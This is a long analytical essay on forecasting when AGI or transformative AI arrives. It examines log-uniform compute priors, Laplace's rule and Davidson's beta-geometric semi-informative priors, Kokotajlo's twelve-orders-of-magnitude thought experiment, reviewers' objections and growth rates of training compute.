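The largest training run known to Epoch AI is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 5.7 orders of magnitude above the lower end of the range. Ruling out those 5.7 orders leaves 77% of the original probability. After rescaling that to 100%, each remaining order gets 5.2%, and the chance that the requirement is above 10^41 FLOP is 26%. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, estimates that a 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, took about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Using that figure instead raises the probability per order from 5.2% to 5.3%.

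Davidson's cheaper scenario for 2036 ended at about 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 came close to that, and the forum post's figure is twice as high, so developers have covered the whole range to which the model assigned a 15% probability, about ten years early. AGI in Davidson's sense did not arrive. This is weak evidence against the model, since the probability was only 15%, but the spending assumption was clearly too low.

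This calculation uses physical compute, so it ignores better algorithms. Davidson also counts a new trial only when someone uses more training compute than anyone has before, so GPT-5 would not count. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* explains that OpenAI chose to expand the later stages of training, where extra compute brought better returns.

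The alternative is to measure everything in effective compute, relative to 2020 algorithms. According to Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Epoch AI found that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy at predicting text fell about threefold a year, which compounds to a factor of 729 over six years. A run of Grok 4's size with late-2026 algorithms would therefore be worth about 3.6 × 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms, which is 8.6 orders of magnitude above the lower end of the range. Each remaining order of magnitude then gets 6.1% of the probability, and 30% lies above the range.

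The yearly factor is uncertain. Redwood Research guessed it was about 4.5, including improvements in what models can do that don't show up in how well they predict text. Six years at that rate gives 4 × 10^30 FLOP and 6.5% per order of magnitude.

Recent algorithmic progress may have been faster still. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for how well 13 of its base models predict a fixed set of the company's own code. The error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. More compute also lowers this error, so the speed-up doesn't measure algorithmic progress alone. But even if algorithms gained an extra factor of ten in 2026, the chance per order of magnitude would rise only from 6.1% to 6.5%.

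The choice of unit therefore only modestly changes the chance per order of magnitude, but mixing units can make a forecast wrong. Suppose a developer carries out a run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028, the forum post's projection. The table shows the chance that this run is enough for transformative AI, assuming algorithms keep improving threefold a year.

| Starting point | End point | Orders crossed | Chance of success |
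|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26, physical | 2 × 10^28, physical | 1.6 | 8% |
| 3.6 × 10^29, effective | 1.3 × 10^32, effective | 2.6 | 16% |
| 5 × 10^26, physical | 1.3 × 10^32, effective | 5.4 | 28% |

The last row is a mistake because it treats all the algorithmic progress between 2020 and 2026 as still to come, and so counts nearly three orders of magnitude that developers have already crossed. The opposite mistake, comparing today's effective compute with the 2028 run's physical compute, would make the 2028 run, which is larger, look smaller than the one before it.

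The gap between 8% and 16% comes from a disagreement about what the range refers to. Davidson doesn't attach a year to his limits. Cotra's estimates concern the compute that would be enough with the knowledge available in 2020, so the effective reading fits the upper end better. The lower end fits either reading, because it depends on the brain's speed and not on any training method.

### Which choices drive the answer

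Write L and U for the exponents at the two ends of the range, c for the exponent of the largest run so far, and m for the probability originally set aside above the range. The chance that the next d orders are enough, given failure so far, is

P = d(1 − m) / [(U − c) + m(c − L)],

as long as those d orders stay within the range. If m is zero, the lower end drops out completely. The failures have then removed everything below c, and what remains is an even spread from c to U, wherever the range began. With a 20% reserve, moving the lower end down by one order adds only 0.2 to a denominator of about 15.

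The next table gives the chance that three more orders of magnitude of compute are enough, starting from late 2026. The two columns refer to different dates because effective compute also grows as algorithms improve, so it increases by three orders of magnitude sooner.

| Assumption | Three more physical orders | Three more effective orders |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's choices | 16% | 18% |
| Lower end at 10^15 FLOP | 14% | 17% |
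| Lower end at 10^26 FLOP | 17% | 20% |
| Upper end at 10^35 FLOP | 25% | 34% |
| Upper end at 10^47 FLOP | 11% | 13% |
| Nothing above the range | 21% | 26% |
| Half the probability above the range | 9% | 10% |
| Upper end at 10^35, nothing above | 36% | 55% |
| Upper end at 10^47, half above | 6% | 7% |

Moving the lower end across eleven orders of magnitude changes the physical answer by about two percentage points. Moving the upper end from 10^35 to 10^47 FLOP lowers it from 25% to 11%, and the choice of reserve matters about as much. Varying both the upper end and the reserve gives answers from 6% to 36%.

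Even a large error in the lower end of the range has almost no effect on a forecast made in 2026, which helps anyone who doubts the brain debugging hypothesis. There are reasons to doubt it, since AGI might run on far less computation than a brain, and Davidson says he doesn't literally believe any of his biological hypotheses.

The best available defence of the upper end is that evolution found general intelligence through a blind search over animal brains, so a search of that size can work. One weakness is that Cotra's figure counts only the computation inside nervous systems. Evolution also had bodies and a whole planet for the animals to live on, and developers who copied the process would have to simulate some substitute for them. If that substitute takes a lot of compute, or if evolution was lucky, 10^41 FLOP may not be enough.

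The figure may also be too high. *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (Kokotajlo 2021), a forum post for the Center on Long-Term Risk (an "OOM" is an order of magnitude), lists ways engineers could use less compute than evolution did. They could start with large-brained land animals instead of the earliest creatures, remove the metabolic penalty for big brains, and reward solving puzzles directly instead of waiting for intelligence to lead to more offspring. Kokotajlo thought it plausible that such shortcuts would cut the compute needed by a factor of a million, which would bring the upper end down to 10^35 FLOP.

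The size of the reserve is even less settled. Davidson used 20% for the log-uniform model, but another model in the same report gives only a 50% chance that evolution's compute would be enough. He expected readers to find 50% too cautious and ask why it wasn't 90%. Part of his answer was that he meant it to be conservative. His report therefore gives grounds for a reserve anywhere from 10% to 50%. On the physical reading, raising the reserve from 10% to 50% lowers the chance for three more orders of magnitude from 18% to 9%.

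### Twelve more orders of magnitude

One way to estimate the upper part of the distribution is to imagine what people would do with far more compute. Kokotajlo imagines that in 2016 a "Compute Fairy" makes every computer a trillion times faster, with memory and bandwidth to match. Researchers have the same ideas they actually had up to 2020, but projects that used 10^23 FLOP can now use 10^35. Estimating the probability that transformative AI appears by the end of 2020 in this scenario amounts to estimating the probability that it requires 10^35 FLOP or less with 2020 algorithms.

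The post describes five projects that would fit the budget:

- a game-playing system the size of a human brain, which learns some 30,000 video games and also reads the internet
- a language model with 10^17 parameters, which developers split into many cooperating copies and improve by selection
- a simulated evolution in a virtual world, with the shortcuts described above
- automated engineering, in which a program designs and tests thousands of variants in detailed simulations
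- a rough simulation of a scanned human brain, which developers tune by running ten billion simulated years of brain activity

Kokotajlo put the probability at 90%, down from 99% to allow for unknown problems and other people's disagreement. Cotra's best guess was about 50%. Kokotajlo calculated that even raising this to 80%, while leaving the rest of Cotra's model unchanged, would mean expecting transformative AI around 2040 instead of 2050.

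Davidson's log-uniform model agrees with Cotra, giving 56% to requirements below 10^35 FLOP before any update and 51% after updating on GPT-3's failure. Davidson was forecasting AGI, which probably takes at least as much compute as transformative AI, so the agreement is looser than it looks. Still, Kokotajlo's argument directly challenges the even spread, because Kokotajlo claims to know something about the range between 10^35 and 10^41 FLOP that the ignorance prior leaves out.

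The argument relies on judging that the projects would work. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah questioned this using the brain simulation project. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so the same search applied to it would take about 3 × 10^17 FLOP and cost roughly $3, yet nobody seemed to have produced a working simulated worm that way. Kokotajlo answered that worms may be unusually hard for their size, because a worm's genes can specify each neuron individually, and that brain simulation was the weakest of the five projects. Shah also argued that human engineers don't usually design much better artefacts than evolution does, and that reproducing what evolution did might take more than twelve further orders of magnitude of compute.

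After talking to people who put the probability below 80%, Kokotajlo later conceded that the scaling trend behind the language-model project might level off. He gave about a 20% chance that it would do so within six orders of magnitude.

Most of the five projects could fail for separate reasons, which supports a probability well above 50%. But the same person imagined and judged all five without being able to test any, and all five would fail if they lacked the same necessary ingredient. The thought experiment is more useful for finding where people disagree than for settling who is right.

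### The dispute over steep distributions

Suppose someone accepts an 80% probability that twelve more orders of magnitude of compute would be enough, but gives only 20% to the first six because transformative AI still feels distant. The seventh to twelfth orders must then get 60%, or 10% each on average. If the remaining 20% is spread evenly over the six orders beyond, up to evolution's 10^41 FLOP, each of those gets about 3%. This person thinks needing eleven more orders is three times as likely as needing thirteen.

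Kokotajlo objected that nobody knows enough about AI to justify such a steep drop. The thought experiment happened to stop at twelve orders of magnitude, and that stopping point has no bearing on how much compute is needed. His post makes a related point about its own simplified calculation. If someone gives 80% to requirements below 10^35 FLOP, their distribution should already be low by that point, which shifts probability towards smaller requirements.

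Some readers defended the drop by arguing that if developers used a trillion times more compute on five different approaches and all of them failed, something fundamental must be missing, and another tenfold increase would be unlikely to supply it. This is a fair reason to think thirteen orders much less likely than eleven. But the five projects would be nearly as impressive with a tenth or a hundredth of the compute, so the drop should be gradual and begin before the twelfth order.

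The better reply is that probability taken away from large amounts of compute should go to all the smaller amounts, not just the largest of them. Just after GPT-3, Davidson's model gives 27% to the next six orders of magnitude, 27% to the six after that, and 47% to everything further away. Suppose the thought experiment persuades a forecaster to cut that last share to 10%. If the remaining possibilities all grow in proportion, the nearer two groups rise to 45% each. Kokotajlo argued for roughly this. Learning how much steel the longest bridge in the world took rules out larger amounts for a local bridge, and it should raise the probability of every smaller amount.

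Proportional growth is correct only if the new evidence is equally likely under each remaining possibility. In a game with two fair coins, you score 1 if the first lands heads, 2 if the first lands tails and the second heads, and 3 if both land tails. The chances are 50%, 25% and 25%. If you learn that the second coin landed heads, a score of 3 is impossible, and growing the other chances in proportion would give 67% and 33%. The right answer is 50% each, because the second flip doesn't affect the first.

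The same could be true of compute. Someone might think that reaching transformative AI within six orders of magnitude would take a surprising new idea, and that evidence about what brute force can do at twelve orders has no bearing on whether anyone will have that idea. The probability on the first six orders would then stay at 27%, and the probability on the next six would rise to 63%. That distribution is steep, but a stated belief about how AI progresses justifies it better than a feeling that AGI is far away would. For most forecasters, the right answer probably lies between the two updates, and an argument from ignorance can't determine where.

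Developers have since crossed the disputed range, and transformative AI has not arrived. If algorithmic progress triples effective compute each year, a run of Grok 4's size with 2026 algorithms would use about six orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-3. A forecaster who had put a 27% probability on transformative AI arriving within that range would have expected no arrival with 73% probability, compared with 55% for a forecaster who had put 45% on it. This is weak evidence for the first, steeper distribution, favouring it by about four to three.

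The update also leaves the two forecasters close together. The steep distribution now gives 86% to the next six effective orders of magnitude and the proportional one gives 82%, while Davidson's even spread gives 36%. Their earlier disagreement about slope matters much less than whether Kokotajlo was right to put 90% on twelve orders initially.

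## Priors that count past effort as failed trials

The log-uniform model's forecasts depend heavily on where its range ends. An older method, which needs no upper limit, treats each year of AI research, or each increase in effort, as an attempt that could have produced AGI but didn't. It uses the number of failures to estimate the chance that the next attempt will succeed.

### Laplace's rule of succession

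The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen on each of the past N days. Three sunrises don't justify certainty about a fourth, even though the sun rose on 100% of the observed days. Laplace assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising each day, and gave every value of that chance between 0 and 1 equal prior probability.

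Davidson begins by applying this reasoning to AGI. AI research is usually dated from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, which gives 64 years of failure by 2020. Suppose each year has the same unknown chance p of producing AGI. The probability of n failures in a row is then (1 − p)^n. If every value of p was equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule makes the density of p after n failures proportional to (1 − p)^n, and the average of p under that density is

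E(p) = 1/(n + 2).

This average is the forecaster's probability that the next year succeeds. It equals the share of successes among all trials after adding two imaginary ones, a success and a failure, to the real ones. After 64 real failures, the share is 1 in 66.

Each further failure lowers the next year's chance slightly, so the probability that all sixteen years to the end of 2036 fail is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 80%.

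That leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

### Rules that use only elapsed time

With many small trials, Laplace's rule gives a chance of t/(T + t) that a wait of T years so far will end within the next t years. For AGI this is 16/(64 + 16), which is again 20%.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published an argument in 1993 that leads to the same formula without any trials. If nothing is special about the moment when we observe something, we are equally likely to be at any point in its lifetime. Gott had seen the Berlin Wall in 1969, eight years after its construction, and calculated a 50% chance that it would last another 2⅔ to 24 years. It fell 20 years later. For AGI, the "lifetime" is the period of research without it. But far more people in 2020 than in 1960 wondered when AGI would arrive. If their numbers keep growing until it does, most of them will live near the end of that period,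 and Gott's reasoning would then point to an earlier date.

In 2013 Fallenstein and Mennen used Laplace's rule as one argument for a Pareto distribution over the date of AGI, as Davidson reports. Under this distribution, the chance that AGI takes at least t years, given that the first T years failed, is (T/t)^α. Setting α to 1 gives Laplace's rule, while setting it to one half lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 11%. A Pareto distribution has no built-in scale, so the chance of success in the next 20 years after 20 years of failure is the same as in the next 30 years after 30 years of failure. Fallenstein and Mennen also suggested forecasting when clear signs of AGI will appear instead of when AGI itself will. This is sensible for any event with obvious precursors, such as a large Martian colony, which we can rule out for next year without a prior.

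The Lindy effect is the tendency of things that have lasted longer to last longer still. People often attribute it to a risk of ending that falls with age, but the philosopher Toby Ord showed that it also arises when the risk is constant, or even rising, as long as we are unsure how large it is. In Laplace's rule, for example, the chance p never changes, but each failure is evidence that p is small.

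### Two faults in Laplace's rule

Someone who applied Laplace's rule at the Dartmouth workshop, before any failures, would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance (1 − 1/11) of arriving within ten. Jeffreys' prior, another standard uninformative prior, gives 82% for ten years. Davidson considers these numbers absurd, since ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. The optimism carries over to later forecasts, because the rule lowers the chance of AGI next year only for the failures so far and leaves out the reasons to have expected a long wait from the start.

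The other fault is that the answer depends on the length of a trial, and nothing about AI research makes a year the right length. The chance of AGI in the first ten years rises to 99% if a trial is a month and falls to 83% if it is two years.

This fault matters less for forecasts made in 2020 than in 1956. Monthly trials give 768 failures by 2020 and 192 more trials by 2036, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is still 20%. The starting assumption has little effect by 2020 because the rule put so much probability on early success. Lowering the starting probability to correct the first fault therefore brings this one back, unless the forecaster chooses the probability and the trial length together.

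Davidson adjusts the probability of success on the first trial to match the length of a trial. For example, a forecaster might decide that the first 20 years of effort should have a 10% chance of success. This requires a first-trial probability of 1/181 with yearly trials and 1/2161 with monthly trials. The two versions then give almost identical forecasts.

### Four inputs instead of one rule

Davidson generalises Laplace's rule by replacing the uniform distribution over p with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. Two numbers fix its shape. They act like counts of imaginary successes, α, and imaginary failures, β, and Laplace's rule sets both to 1. Each real failure adds 1 to β, so after n failures

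E(p) = α/(α + β + n).

Let γ = (α + β)/α. Dividing the top and bottom by α gives

E(p) = 1/(γ + n/α).

Before any failures, this equals 1/γ, the first-trial probability. The parameter α is the number of virtual successes. A large γ means the task looked hard from the beginning, and n/α measures how much harder the failures have made it look. The number of trials until the first success has a beta-geometric distribution.

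The forecaster has to choose four inputs:

- the first-trial probability
- the number of virtual successes
- the start of the regime, the date from which failures count as evidence
- the definition of a trial

The number of virtual successes sets how quickly failures change the forecaster's mind. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100.

| Virtual successes | Chance for the next trial after 50 failures | After 100 failures |
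|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/600 | 1/1100 |
| 0.5 | 1/200 | 1/300 |
| 1 | 1/150 | 1/200 |
| 10 | 1/105 | 1/110 |

Fifty failures are not surprising if the yearly chance is 1%, so Davidson considers the drop to 1/600 too steep. A hundred failures would happen only 37% of the time at that rate, so the fall to 1/110 seems too small. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1, and mostly uses 1. The choice reflects how similar the forecaster thinks AGI is to other projects. Someone who knew of many very similar projects of equal difficulty could justify a high value, because a few failures should not change their estimate much.

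The start of the regime matters little when the first-trial probability is low. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, starting in 2000 instead of 1956 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, lowers the chance to 0.22%, but this treats a year in ancient Egypt as equal to a year of modern research. When Davidson weights each year by technological progress, measured by the growth of French income per person, all the time before 1956 counts as about 139 modern years and the chance is 3.1%.

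### From 1/300 to 4%

With one virtual success the arithmetic is easy. After n failures, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

m/(γ − 1 + n + m).

With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and 64 years of failure, the chance of AGI in the next 16 years is 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2%. Laplace's rule is the same calculation with a first-trial probability of 1/2 (γ = 2). A first-trial probability of 1/300 implies that, when research began, AGI had a 25% chance of arriving within a century and a 50% chance within 299 years.

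The first-trial probability matters more than anything else in the framework. A value of 1/50 gives a 12% chance of AGI by 2036, 1/100 gives 8.9%, 1/1000 gives 1.5% and 1/3000 gives 0.5%. Davidson estimates it from reference classes, which are groups of past cases that resemble AGI in some respect.

The class he trusts most contains ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. His 11 successful examples took a median of 75 years. Because he picked successes, he adjusts downwards to a conservative estimate of 1/300. His optimistic estimate is 1/50 and his floor is 1/3000. Another class contains developments that transformed work and society. He counts two, the Neolithic and industrial revolutions, and assumes that such changes are more likely in years with more technological progress, which gives a ceiling of 1/130.

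Two weaker reference classes also support the range. The first is technologies as transformative as AGI. If scientists are now working on ten of them, a high probability for each would predict more breakthroughs per decade than have occurred, so the probability should stay below about 1/100. The second is famous mathematical conjectures. About one in 170 unsolved conjectures is resolved each year, though he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

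He settles on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 with a best guess of 1/300, and admits that a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more. Anyone who picks the number today knows that AGI did not arrive in the twentieth century. If that knowledge leads them to pick a lower number, and they then update on 64 failures, they count the same evidence twice.

Epoch AI's explainer *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) concludes that the choice of reference classes greatly affects the results. That seems right, because the forecast for 2036 is calculated from an opinion about how hard AGI looked in 1956, and the mathematics can't determine that opinion.

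### Counting researchers and compute instead of years

A calendar year is a crude definition of a trial, because the field did far more research in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI, or as a 1% increase in the compute used for the largest training run so far.

The use of percentages comes partly from a standard economic model of research:

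dA/dt = δ L A^φ.

Here A is the level of AI technology, L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ captures whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder. In the twentieth century, technology grew at only a steady rate while the number of researchers grew exponentially, which implies that φ is below 1. Solving the equation then gives A = kR^m, where R is total researcher-years, k is a constant and m = 1/(1 − φ). Each 1% increase in R therefore raises A by the same percentage, which is about 2% if φ is 0.5. Davidson assumes that equal percentage gains in technology are equally likely to bring AGI, so equal percentage increases in total research are equally likely to bring it too.

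That last assumption is debatable. The main argument for it is that counting trials in absolute units implies too much confidence about when AGI will arrive. With one virtual success, the middle half of the probability runs from a third of the median number of trials to three times the median, a ninefold range. If a trial were a single researcher-year, and total research grew by 11% a year, the field would cover that range in about 21 years. A forecaster who claimed to know almost nothing would then be 50% confident that AGI would arrive within a particular 21-year window. Defining a trial as a percentage increase in total research avoids this. If the median were 20 orders of magnitude above the starting point, the middle half would run from about 7 to 60 orders of magnitude above it.

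To set the first-trial probability for researcher-years, Davidson assumes that the yearly estimate of 1/300 suits a field that grows at the usual pace, and takes that pace to be 4.3% a year, the average growth of American research from 1930 to 2014. AI papers had been growing at about 11%. A year of AI research at that rate contains about two and a half times as many trials as a typical year. The 64 years of failure then count as about 159 typical years, and the 16 years to 2036 count as about 40, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is

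40/(299 + 159 + 40) ≈ 8%.

In this sum, faster growth adds future trials, which raises the chance, but it also adds past failures, which lowers it. This is why growth two and a half times as fast only doubles the result.

Davidson also converts compute into research, treating one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of compute. This is because OpenAI found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given score on an image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about 5.5 doublings, while total researcher-years in AI roughly doubled.

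At typical growth, research doubles in about 16 years, so each doubling of compute is worth about 3.3 typical years. Davidson starts the count at the compute that one dollar would buy in 1956. By 2020 the price of computation had fallen by 11 orders of magnitude, and spending on the largest run had reached $4.6 million. That makes about 59 doublings, or 193 typical years of failure. His cheaper scenario for 2036 adds 11 doublings, worth about 36 years, and his expensive one adds 21, worth about 69:

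36/(299 + 193 + 36) ≈ 7% and 69/(299 + 193 + 69) ≈ 12%.

The average is about 10%. Two other versions take the median compute requirement from biology. One places it at a human lifetime's worth of computation, counts trials from 1956, and gives 12%. The other places it at evolution's 10^41 FLOP, counts trials only from 10^21 FLOP, and gives 17%. Davidson averages these three with the log-uniform model and gets 15%.

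### What drives the results

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute in the largest run | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Every figure is the chance of AGI by 2036, given none by 2020. The last column starts counting around 2000, when, by Davidson's estimate, $1 billion could first buy a computer as fast as the brain. A late start raises the forecast a lot when the first-trial probability is high, because it discards most of the failures that would have lowered the forecast.

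The combined estimate gives 30% prior weight to each of the three kinds of trial and 10% to AGI being impossible. The weights then shift towards the hypotheses that gave the highest probability to the failure to build AGI so far. A forecaster who kept the weights fixed would contradict themselves. Suppose, for example, you think it equally likely that a button makes a sound half the time and that it never makes one. The chance that you will never hear a sound is at least 50%. But if you never update, you give each of the first three presses a 25% chance of making a sound, which puts the chance of three silent presses at only 42%.

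The resulting probability is 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Pessimistic choices for every input lower the 2036 figure to 1%, and optimistic ones raise it to 18%. Davidson considers both ends fairly extreme, because each combines several independent choices that shift the estimate in the same direction.

Past failures make it hard to justify a forecast above about 15% for AGI by 2036, unless one starts counting them late. But they can't by themselves justify a forecast much below 5%. Even Laplace's rule, which starts at even odds, still gives between 5% and 7% after updating on every year since 5000 BC with suitable weights. Someone who puts the probability at 1% has to believe that AGI looked extremely hard before anyone tried, or has to use evidence that these priors leave out.

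Davidson also calculated that if no AGI had appeared by 2025, his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. None had, so 4.6% is now the more relevant figure. However, it still relies on his projections of spending and research, and developers have increased compute much faster than he expected.

### A long tail and no upper end

With each failure, the next order of magnitude of compute becomes more likely to succeed under a log-uniform prior but less likely under a beta-geometric prior. The contrast is clearest for the beta-geometric prior that starts at 10^21 FLOP and has a median of 10^41 FLOP, because Davidson's log-uniform model has the same starting point and median.

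| Orders of magnitude crossed without AGI | Next order is enough: beta-geometric | Next order is enough: log-uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| 2.5 (GPT-3) | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| 6 | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 2.8% | 10% |
| 19 | 2.5% | 17% |

The two models give similar forecasts near GPT-3's level of compute and differ strongly only about the distant future. This is partly because one leaves 50% probability above 10^41 FLOP and the other leaves 20%. But the direction of the trend comes from the shape of the distributions. With each failure, the log-uniform forecaster rules out some of a finite set of possibilities, while the beta-geometric forecaster learns that the task is harder than it looked.

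Beta-geometric priors have very long tails. With yearly trials and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the prior gives an 11% chance that AGI takes more than 2,500 years of effort and a 3% chance that it takes more than 10,000. Halving the number of virtual successes raises these to 24% and 12%. After enough failures, every prior in the family behaves like a Pareto distribution, and the first-trial probability stops mattering.

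These priors fit badly with a confident upper limit because their long tails turn it into a strong, unintended belief about the bottom of the range. With one virtual success, it takes nine times as many trials to reach a 90% chance of success as it takes to reach 50%. This explains the earlier example, in which 90% confidence in a range from 10^20 to 10^40 FLOP put more than half the probability below 10^23. If each order of magnitude is a trial, the chance of success must reach 90% after twenty trials, so it reaches 50% after only 2.2, and the first order of magnitude alone gets 31% of the probability. Raising the confidence in 10^40 from 90% to 95% raises that share to 49%.

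A normal distribution over the date has the opposite fault. Its tail falls so fast that a forecaster using it would grow more confident of success in the next year as centuries of failure passed. Davidson makes this point and credits it to Fallenstein and Mennen.

### Several requirements, or an impossible one

These priors also make the first year of research the most likely single year for AGI, but AGI was surely less likely in 1957 than in 1970. Davidson addresses this with a conjunctive model, in which AGI requires several independent achievements, such as good planning and good memory, each with its own prior.

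If AGI requires two achievements, each must have a first-trial probability of about 1/100 for AGI to keep its 25% chance in the first century. The chance that both are complete after n years is (n/(99 + n))², which is 15.4% after 64 years and 20.0% after 80. The chance of AGI by 2036, given none by 2020, is therefore (20.0 − 15.4)/(100 − 15.4), or 5.4%, compared with 4.2% for the simple model. With a hundred achievements, it is 6.9%.

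Adding requirements raises the forecast because the total probability for the first century stays fixed, so any probability removed from the early decades moves to the later ones. A sequential model, in which each step must wait for the one before, shifts probability the same way but more strongly.

The result depends on not knowing how many achievements remain. If a forecaster knows that two are still missing after 64 years of trying, and applies Laplace's rule to each, the chance that both arrive by 2036 is 20% × 20%, or 4%. With three missing, it is 0.8%. That figure would hold even if the other 997 of 1,000 achievements were complete, because the model assumes that easy successes elsewhere are no evidence about the remaining three. Davidson calls this assumption aggressive. A sceptic who relies on it needs to show that the missing achievements are unrelated and that researchers have been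 working on them all along.

Another possibility is that no amount of effort will produce AGI. Suppose a forecaster initially gives this a 20% probability, then updates on 64 years of failure.

| First-trial probability if AGI is possible | AGI by 2036, if certainly possible | AGI by 2036, with 20% on impossible | Weight on impossible by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 1.2% | 94% |
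| 1/10 | 18% | 5.9% | 67% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.9% | 37% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 6.3% | 29% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 3.2% | 23% |

Laplace's rule does badly when the only alternative is that AGI is impossible. It makes 64 years of failure so unlikely that the forecaster ends up 94% sure AGI can't exist. Someone who began by thinking AGI would be easy therefore gives it a lower probability by 2036 than someone who began by thinking it would be hard. Davidson treats this as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20.

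### The reviewers' objections

One criticism in the academic reviews that Open Philanthropy commissioned is that AI research is not a series of independent trials with a constant chance of success, because progress builds on earlier progress and nobody could have built AGI in the first three years. Davidson responds, both in the report and in a reply to the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, that the trials are only a convenient way to generate a distribution over the total effort required, and that this distribution is what needs to be reasonable. He argues that any other reasonable shape with the same starting point and the same response to failure would change the 2036 forecast by less than a factor of two.

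The conjunctive model supports him, because even with a hundred requirements the forecast rose only from 4.2% to 6.9%. But he tried few alternatives, and he describes his general argument as inconclusive. That argument also assumes we don't know how far through the process the field is, which many critics would dispute.

A commenter on the forum version of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* argued more bluntly that a "first trial" of AGI is not clear-cut and can't have a sensible probability. This objection is fair if one takes the phrase literally. It is weaker if the first-trial probability is just a compact way to state a belief about the first fifty or hundred years, which is how Davidson chose it.

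In *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), the economist Robin Hanson criticized the report's presentation, contrasting papers that scatter key assumptions through the text with an ideal mathematical paper, which states them all at the start. The 8% does depend on many assumptions, including the growth rate of a typical field, the exchange rate between research and compute, and weights that Davidson says he set by intuition.

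A third reviewer objected to giving any single probability. The reviewer wanted a set of weighted distributions, so that a well-founded 8% would look different from a guess, and more attention to events that no list of inputs covers, such as a government hostile to AI research. The reviewer also thought the forecast would be of little interest until someone used it to make a decision.

Davidson's reply included an example in which averaging the distributions into one number is harmless for someone who maximises expected value but not for someone who wants to limit their worst regret. Suppose investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far, and not investing is worth 1 either way. Four of five equally weighted distributions imply that AGI is far, and one implies that it is near. The expected value of investing is 3/5, which is less than 1, so someone who maximises expected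 value will not invest. Someone who wants to limit their worst regret will invest, because the most they could regret is 1 if they invest and 2 if they don't.

### Why simple priors deserve suspicion

Davidson set out to use an uninformative prior but came to distrust such priors. *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* points out that Laplace's rule would give the same forecast for AGI as for building a ladder to the moon or touching a goat, because the rule ignores what is being forecast and so discards information that everyone has. Davidson is also suspicious of priors that rely on symmetry or maximum entropy, including the log-uniform distribution when Jaynes's argument is its only support. He recommends basing a prior on several reference classes instead, even when each is a poor match.

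His simplest example is a new building. Most buildings stand for decades, and a month without demolition is hardly evidence that this one won't. But someone who knew only that it had stood for a month would predict, by Laplace's rule, that it would probably last about another month. The rule becomes reasonable only when something has lasted much longer than anyone expected, because its age then outweighs our initial beliefs.

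If the first-trial probability of transformative AI was 1/300, 64 years of failure have lowered the yearly chance only to 1/364, so the estimate still comes mostly from the reference classes used to set that first probability. A forecaster who thinks those classes are badly chosen will get little help from the record of failure, which would have to continue for several more centuries before the starting guess stopped mattering.

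## From a prior over compute to a probability for each year

A prior over compute gives a chance of success for each order of magnitude, but it has no dates in it. To forecast by year, we also need to know how quickly developers cross the orders. Let h be the chance that the next order of magnitude is enough, given failure so far, and let g be the number of orders that developers cross in a year. Then

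P(arrival this year, given none before) ≈ h × g.

If the largest training run grows by a factor of F each year, g is the base-10 logarithm of F. Tenfold annual growth gives a g of 1, and doubling gives about 0.3. The rule is approximate because h changes as developers cross more orders of magnitude, but the change over a single year is small.

### Growth rates

Astral Codex Ten's 2026 blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives the growth rates that John Crox found in 2025 when checking a later version of Cotra's forecast against Epoch AI's data. The physical compute in frontier training runs grew about 3.6-fold a year, because developers spent more, each dollar bought more computation and the runs lasted longer. Better algorithms also made each FLOP about three times as useful every year, so effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year.

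Compute would grow much more slowly if developers stopped raising their budgets. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, which is growth of about 1.3 times a year.

The table applies the rule to 2027, using the log-uniform prior from 10^21 to 10^41 FLOP. It starts from Grok 4's compute, so the chance per order of magnitude has risen from the original 4%.

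| Growth of the largest run | Orders a year | Chance per order | Chance of AGI in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute, 3.6 times a year | 0.56 | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| Effective compute, 10.7 times a year | 1.03 | 6.1% | 6.3% |
| Flat spending, algorithms still improve threefold | 0.60 | 6.1% | 3.6% |
| Flat spending, physical compute only | 0.12 | 5.2% | 0.6% |

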